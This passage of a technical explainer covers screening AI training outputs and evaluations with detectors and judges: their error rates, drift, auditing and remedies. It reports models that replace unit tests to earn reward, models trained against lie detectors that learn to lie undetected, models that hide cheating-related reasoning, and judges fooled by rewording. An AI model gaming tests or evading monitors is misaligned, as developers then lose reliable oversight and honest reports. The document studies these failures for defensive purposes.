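| Replaces the tests | 100 | 3.5 (for the 20 kept) | 1.1 |

Screening discards every wrong answer that replaces the tests, so replacing them appears to guarantee success. With the penalty, those wrong answers stay in and lower the average, so the model gains nothing by replacing the tests.

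Once the model replaces the tests on nearly every problem, almost all of its wrong answers count as hacks. With a solution rate of 20%, about 80% of its answers would be hacks. Screening drops them, so the model no longer receives a low reward for being wrong.

The screen made no errors by its own definition, but it didn't flag a behaviour that leads to hacking. A less precise detector that flagged every answer with a replaced test function would have raised false alarms by that definition, but it would probably have worked better. This is one reason Wong and colleagues pair screening with a low threshold.

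### When the remaining failures are harder to detect

A detector's sensitivity can fall during training even when the detector doesn't influence the training. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to place a cube in a tray. A fixed vision-language model judged from a picture whether each attempt had succeeded. The researchers didn't use these verdicts in training and used only attempts that the simulator confirmed as successes.

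In one common failure, a "hover", the arm was still holding the cube above the tray's floor at the end. The table gives averages over 20 repetitions. For the middle column, Guan and colleagues fitted the arm's settings to all of its attempts, good and bad, to see how much the fitting alone changed the results.

| | No training | Fitted to all attempts | Trained on true successes |
|---|---|---|---|
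| Attempts that succeeded | 66.8% | 66.7% | 97.0% |
| Attempts that ended in a hover | 15.9% | 17.6% | 1.8% |
| Hovers that the judge missed | 31.1% | 41.4% | 50.0% |
| Missed hovers as a share of all attempts | 5.0% | 7.2% | 0.9% |

The trained arm made far fewer undetected errors, but the share of hovers that the judge detected fell from 69% to 50%. The remaining hovers were more often below the rim of the tray, where the rim could hide the gap under the cube from the camera. In a separate test, the judge accepted 148 of 160 hovers below the rim and none of 160 above it.

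A fall in sensitivity during training doesn't by itself show that a model has learned to evade a detector, because easy failures may have disappeared first. Fitting the arm to all of its attempts also raised the miss rate, so part of the effect comes from this study's fitting method. The controller used the same height settings whether or not it released the cube, so learning to place cubes lower probably lowered the hovers too. A neural network might not behave this way.

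Earlier training can also affect detection. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) compared models after training that rewarded hacking. Monitors caught fewer hacks by models that had previously been taught to follow a written set of principles than by a model that had not.

### When stricter acceptance makes training worse

Guan and colleagues also used judges to select the training data, in eight combinations of judge, task and camera position. In three, a stricter threshold raised the arm's final success rate by about 11 percentage points. In another, it lowered the rate from 91.4% to 72.8%. That threshold had accepted only about a third of true successes in an earlier test, so the arm had too few good examples to learn from.

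In the same combination, asking the judge to confirm each accepted attempt from a second camera angle gave a success rate of 93.8%. The second picture gave the judge new information, while the stricter threshold only meant that it had to be more confident about the first picture. Each figure is an average of only five repetitions, but a 20-point difference is hard to attribute to chance.

Strict screening causes a similar problem in GRPO, where every dropped answer leaves fewer to compare. If the detector flags most of a group, the model may learn almost nothing from that prompt. False alarms can therefore seriously limit learning when a model trains on a limited number of its own attempts.

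Guan and colleagues also used the robot experiments to test the effect of systematic errors. In each round, they shuffled the judge's verdicts among the true successes and, separately, among the true failures. This kept the number of misses and false alarms the same but removed any pattern in them. In one combination, the arm succeeded 75.8% of the time with the real verdicts and 92.8% with the shuffled ones. Only four of the eight combinations showed a clear increase in the targeted failures with the real verdicts, so systematic errors don't always do more harm than random ones.

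### Traits that pass through clean data

A careful enough reader could see the flaws in the undesirable outputs discussed so far. Research on *subliminal learning* suggests that a model can also pick up a trait from data that contain no sign of it.

Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their method. A "teacher" model is told, for example, to be obsessed with cats, and then writes something unrelated, such as continuations of number sequences. A "student" model trained only on those numbers sometimes expresses a fondness for cats too. Cloud and colleagues found this reliably with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also in an open model, Qwen2.5-7B. They reported that misalignment could spread in the same way.

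The effect also occurs in ordinary prose. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), the teacher paraphrased existing text, and strict filters removed any paraphrase that strayed from the original meaning. Training on the rest still raised a student's preference for dolphins by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins, and by 18.1 when it contradicted the preference. For eagles, the increases were 11.1 and 12.8 points.

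If these results hold up, they are a problem for the screening-error model, which assumes that each item is either good or bad. A person reading any one of these paraphrases would correctly call it harmless. The trait comes from a pattern across many items, so a detector that checks items one at a time may have nothing to flag, whatever its threshold.

The pattern seems to depend on details of the models rather than the meaning of the text. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, added random noise to the weights of both teacher and student. The noise made the transfer 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama.

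Researchers still dispute how widely the effect occurs. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. That paper concentrates on open models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so it can't settle what caused the results on GPT-4o. The evidence is also mostly limited to teachers and students that start from the same model, as they do when a developer trains a model on its own accepted outputs. Results for teachers and students that start from different models are mixed.

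Looking beyond the content of each item may help. Hadley and Gultepe found that the changes such data would make to a student's weights were correlated with the direction of the teacher's trait, and a test might be based on this correlation. Data attribution estimates which training examples are responsible for a behaviour so that a developer can remove them, but *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) concludes that it does not reliably filter out subliminal learning.

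*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests recording which model produced each output and testing that model for unwanted traits. Testing one model may be easier than checking thousands of outputs. The approach works only if the tests reveal the trait, and a model that hides it could pass them.

### Whether to train against a detector at all

Many safety researchers think developers should not train against a detector. Their usual argument is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. Wong and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues in which penalising a model for reasoning about cheating could leave the cheating in place and teach the model to hide its reasoning. Cundy and Gleave share the concern, since even in their successful runs the model's best strategy was still to lie without getting caught.

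When training against a detector fails to improve the model, it also makes the detector less useful as an alarm. A developer who never trains against the detector can treat a rise in flags as evidence that something has gone wrong. After such training, a fall in flags might mean that the model behaves better or that it has learned to evade detection.

Cundy and Gleave reply that the result depends on conditions a developer can control. Their honest models came from sensitive detectors, strong regularization or an algorithm with little exploration. They also expect developers to use detectors in labelling despite the warnings, because it saves money. Flagging possible lies to human labellers is enough to create the same incentive.

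The two main studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. Wong and colleagues used GRPO with a regularization coefficient (β) of 0.001 and detectors that caught between half and two-thirds of hacks. Cundy and Gleave would predict evasion under those conditions, because their models mostly told undetected lies when detector sensitivity was about 70% and β was below 0.05. This comparison of β is rough because the two studies used different rewards. Wong and colleagues' coding results are therefore weak evidence against training with a highly sensitive detector and strong regularization.

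Developers of the largest models may not be able to meet those conditions. Cundy and Gleave note that developers train reasoning models with ever lower values of β, and strong regularization also limits how much a model can improve. Neither study tested a model with more than 8 billion parameters, and both used behaviours that researchers could label reliably. If nobody knows how to label a kind of deception, a developer can't check that a detector catches 90% of it.

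Training on easier problems can remove some of the incentive to cheat without a detector. Wong and colleagues replaced the coding problems with easier ones, which raised the model's initial solve rate from 20% to 49%. The share of unmonitored runs that ended in hacking fell from 100% to 60%. Doubling the length of training barely changed the rate of hacking, so the easier problems had not merely delayed it.

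## Checking whether the error rates still hold

People measure a detector's sensitivity and specificity on a particular set of labelled items. These rates can change when users ask for different things, when a developer replaces a model, or when training teaches a model to produce outputs that the detector misses. The flag rate, the share of items that the detector flags, is the easiest number to monitor because it needs no labels. But it depends on prevalence as well as the detector's error rates, so a change in the flag rate may not mean that the error rates have changed.

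### What a falling flag rate can mean

At the looser setting of the running example, the detector flags 8.75% of outputs. Suppose it flags only 6.75% of the next 10,000. A fall in prevalence from 5% to 2.3% would explain the change, but so would a fall in sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.40 or a small rise in specificity.

| Explanation | Bad flagged | Good flagged | Share of flagged that are bad | Bad accepted | Residual contamination |
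|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence fell to 2.3% | 187 | 488 | 28% | 47 | 0.5% |
| Sensitivity fell to 0.40 | 200 | 475 | 30% | 300 | 3.2% |
| Specificity rose to 0.97 | 400 | 275 | 59% | 100 | 1.1% |

In the second case, the developer accepts three times as many bad outputs as before, even though the lower flag rate looks like an improvement. Reading the flagged outputs would point to the third explanation if it were true, but would do little to distinguish the first two.

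A random sample of 300 accepted outputs can distinguish a fall in prevalence from a fall in sensitivity. It should contain about 1.5 bad outputs if prevalence fell and 9.7 if sensitivity fell. Suppose a developer concludes that sensitivity fell if the sample contains five or more bad outputs, and that prevalence fell otherwise. The developer would be wrong about 2% of the time when prevalence fell and 3% of the time when sensitivity fell. The sample is too small to detect a subtler change, since a fall in sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.70 would raise the expected number of bad outputs only from 3.3 to 4.9.

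A steady flag rate doesn't guarantee that the error rates still hold either. If prevalence doubled to 10% while sensitivity fell to 0.425, the detector would still flag 8.75% of outputs, but contamination would rise from 1.1% to 6.3%.

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) lowered a judge's flag rate without changing what the outputs meant. They had a language model rewrite 100 responses, half of them harmful, in the style of a story. A human annotator who hadn't seen the original labels gave every story the same label as its original. The HarmBench judge, a classifier built for safety tests, missed 12% of the harmful originals but 36% of the harmful stories, and its false-alarm rate fell from 22% to 14%. Its flag rate therefore dropped from 55% to 39%. An evaluator who corrected the 39% using the original error rates would estimate that 26% of the stories were harmful,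 about half the true figure.

Some methods test for a drop in accuracy without new labels. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) uses signals such as a classifier's confidence to estimate how likely each of its verdicts is to be right, then tests whether the average estimate has fallen by more than a set margin. On satellite images, the method reliably detected accuracy drops of more than 3%. However, it needs the estimates to be calibrated on the new data, which Pouget and colleagues acknowledge a developer can't generally assume. Accuracy can also fall only slightly when misses rise sharply. In the running example, the fall in sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.40 triples the misses but lowers accuracy only from 94.25% to 92.25%.

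### Changes that call for a new measurement

Some changes should prompt a new measurement of the error rates even if the flag rate hasn't moved. The most obvious is a new generator, which includes the old model after further training. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested four safety judges on the outputs of four open models under attack. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, where guessing would score 50%, the HarmBench judge's accuracy was as low as 45% on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to direct requests and up to 58% on Gemma 27B's answers.

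*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) concludes that judges in such tests do little better than chance. That conclusion is too broad for ordinary screening, because people labelled only outputs that another judge had flagged. This left out most of the obvious refusals, which are easy to judge, and every harmful output that judge missed. The difference between the two models is better evidence, since the same selection applied to both.

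Changing the grading prompt can affect a detector's error rate as much as changing the generator. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) added fixed text around 600 replies, left the replies themselves unchanged, and counted each correct verdict that flipped as an error. With one grading prompt, one of these additions made GPT-4o-mini accept 19.9% of the harmful replies it had previously caught, compared with only 1.7% with another prompt. Both prompts included an instruction to ignore tone, so a developer would have struggled to predict the difference by reading them. The error rate also varied by generator. With the first prompt, the same addition reversed 39% of correct verdicts on harmful replies from Vicuna-13B but only 8% on those from GPT-4.

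Additions that changed only the tone had much less effect, reversing about 2% of correct verdicts from the two most affected judges. Before interpreting a difference that small, a developer should check how often the judge's verdict changes when it grades the same reply again. When Zhou and colleagues had DeepSeek-Chat grade the same replies three times, its verdicts differed on 4.8% of them, a larger share than any of the additions reversed.

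Replacing the judge with a newer version is another reason to recheck the error rates, even if the prompt and threshold stay the same. In one test, *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) replaced Mistral-Small 3.1 with version 3.2 as a reviewer of proposals. The new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, so no threshold could separate them, and 59% of the top-30% selection changed.

A judge can also become less accurate without changing. *PromptOps* (2026) calls this *judge drift* and attributes it to changes in users' behaviour, an application's rules or the mix of cases. The developer should therefore measure the error rates again before adding documents from a new data source to the pool.

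The last trigger is a new definition of "bad". *A Coin Flip for Safety* counts an output as harmful if it shows an intent to comply, even if its instructions wouldn't work. If a developer switched to a definition that required usable instructions, prevalence and both error rates could change even though the outputs and the detector stayed the same. The developer would have to relabel the old calibration sample before using it again.

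### Finding out what changed

When a judge's scores get worse, either the judge or the outputs may have changed. *Who Drifted* (2026) separates the two with a fixed set of items that people have already labelled. Any shift in the judge's scores on those items must come from the judge. But a fixed set won't show whether an unchanged judge is failing on new kinds of output, so the developer also needs labels for recent outputs.

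| What happened | Sensitivity on the fixed set | Bad items in a fresh sample of accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|
| The model produces fewer bad outputs | Same | Fewer |
| A new judge version misses more | Lower | More |
| An unchanged judge misses new kinds of bad output | Same | More |

Agreement between judges cannot replace fresh labels. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found types of request on which the judges agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong.

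### Auditing again and again

Repeating an audit makes a false warning more likely, just as testing many thresholds does. If each weekly audit uses a new sample and has a 5% chance of a false warning, the chance of at least one false warning in a year is 93%. Adding each week's labels to the earlier ones makes the risk grow more slowly. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated surveys with no real effect and ran a conventional 5% test after every ten respondents, from 100 to 2,500. The result was statistically significant at some point in about 35% of the simulations.

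*Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) found the same problem in simulated leaderboards of equally good models. Two conventional methods made a false statement in 30% and 51% of runs when checked 200 times, but in less than 4% when checked once as planned, so the repeated checks caused the errors.

*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) shows that the opposite mistake also accumulates when a system keeps changing. If a test approves an unacceptable version 0.5% of the time, a developer who tests 100 such versions still has a 39% chance of approving at least one.

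An *anytime-valid* test keeps its stated error rate however often the developer looks at the results. Such tests made errors in less than 5% of runs in one of the two simulation studies and in 1.6% in the other. Many of them use the betting method described earlier for certifying thresholds. For example, a developer who wants a warning when contamination exceeds 1.5% could start with one unit of imaginary money and have people read random accepted outputs one at a time. Each bad output doubles the money, and each good one multiplies it by 0.97/0.985, or about 0.985.

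If contamination is exactly 1.5%, the average multiplier is

0.015 × 2 + 0.985 × (0.97/0.985) = 1

so the money doesn't grow on average, and at lower contamination it tends to shrink. *Ville's inequality*, which *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) gives as the basis for such monitoring, then limits the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units to 1 in 20. The developer can check after every output and issue a warning at 20 units. If sensitivity has fallen to 0.40, this takes about 450 readings on average.

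A long period of good performance delays the warning. After 1,000 readings at the original contamination of 1.1%, the developer would typically have about 0.0005 units left. If sensitivity then fell to 0.40, it would take about 1,000 more readings to get back to one unit. The developer should therefore start a new bet after each of the changes described above, and divide the 5% error allowance among the bets.

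### Conformal selective acting

*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) uses similar bets to decide which outputs to release. In its example, a hospital updates its medical assistant every week, and the contract allows at most 5% of released answers to fail an automatic check of doses and guidelines. The method runs a separate bet for each of 15 thresholds and certifies a threshold once its bet's winnings are large enough. It then uses the loosest certified threshold, or releases nothing if none is certified.

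They tested the method with limits from 5% to 40%. A "stream" in the table is one sequence of outputs.

| Test | Streams | Streams over the limit | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight specialist datasets | 480 | 0 | 53% on average at the main limits |
| Models updated during the test | 100 | 0 | At least 50% at the main limits |
| Data reordered to be difficult | 160 | 0 | Zero in 9 of 16 settings |

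The last row contradicts Khosravi and Huo's claim that their method was the only one of ten to stay within the limit without refusing everything in any setting. Refusing may still have been the right response to those streams. Kotte's monitor likewise certified none of his 16 severe changes of dataset, but it accepted 65% to 97% of outputs when the target was achievable.

The method also uses the automatic check as ground truth. A developer auditing a detector's misses would need human labels instead, and people can't label everything. Khosravi and Huo tested the effect of having fewer labels by checking only a random fraction of the answers to mathematics problems, with an error limit of 40%. When they checked every answer, the first certification took about 70 answers, and 1 of 20 streams exceeded the limit at some point. When they checked a tenth, the first certification took about 705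 answers, and 6 of 20 streams exceeded the limit. The average error rate at the end was only 18%, but the perfect record in the table evidently depends on having many labels.

### Withdrawing an earlier acceptance

When an audit shows that contamination is over the limit, the developer should first stop accepting new items at the current threshold. This causes delay and, if nobody can store the waiting items, loss of material. In the version of Khosravi and Huo's method that restarts at set times, each restart cancels every certified threshold, and certifying again takes roughly 100 to 400 rounds. A developer who relies on human readers and has a 1% limit needs at least 299 clean readings.

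When an audit fails, everything accepted since the last successful audit is in doubt. Suppose the developer screens 10,000 outputs a week, audits every four weeks, and sensitivity fell to 0.40 just after an audit. By the next audit, the developer will have accepted 37,300 outputs, of which 1,200 are bad instead of the expected 400. Weekly audits would leave only one week's outputs in doubt but take four times as much reading. Recording the generator, detector version and prompt for each accepted output can narrow the search for bad outputs if the fall followed a known change.

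The developer can then rescore the doubtful outputs with a revised detector. One week's accepted outputs include 9,025 good ones and 300 bad ones. If the revised detector catches 80% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones, it removes 240 bad outputs and 451 good ones, and contamination falls to 0.7%. This requires one run of the detector, and the developer must either lose the 451 good outputs or have people read all 691 flagged ones.

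The revised detector may do worse than that, because the old one already missed every bad output in the pile. If the new one catches only 40% of them, contamination is still 2.1%. The developer should measure its sensitivity on misses found in the audit, excluding any used to revise it. *PromptOps* warns that a new prompt can fix known failures but introduce errors on cases the judge used to get right, so the test should also include those cases.

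Correcting a published score takes less work if the evaluator kept the outputs and raw counts, because the correction then needs new labels but no new model outputs. With the old error rates, the Rogan–Gladen formula converts the flag rate of 6.75% into a violation rate of 2.3%. With a newly measured sensitivity of 0.40, it gives the true rate of 5%. But Youden's J has fallen from 0.75 to 0.35, so the same error in the flag rate now causes more than twice as large an error in the result.

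A correction can also change which system looks best. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the researchers multiplied each attack's reported success rate by the judge's precision, and the attack with the highest reported rate ended up with the lowest. This adjustment removes false alarms but doesn't account for successful attacks that the judge missed.

Retraining is usually the most expensive remedy. Deleting bad outputs from the dataset doesn't change a model that has already trained on them. The developer has to return to a version saved before the model saw them, repeat the later training and evaluate the result again. If the bad outputs were present from the start, the developer has to repeat the whole run. Before retraining, the developer can test whether the model has learned the unwanted behaviour, or compare small models trained with and without the suspect outputs, as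 researchers do for pretraining filters. If the behaviour is rare or hard to test for, a small difference is weaker evidence that the outputs had little effect.
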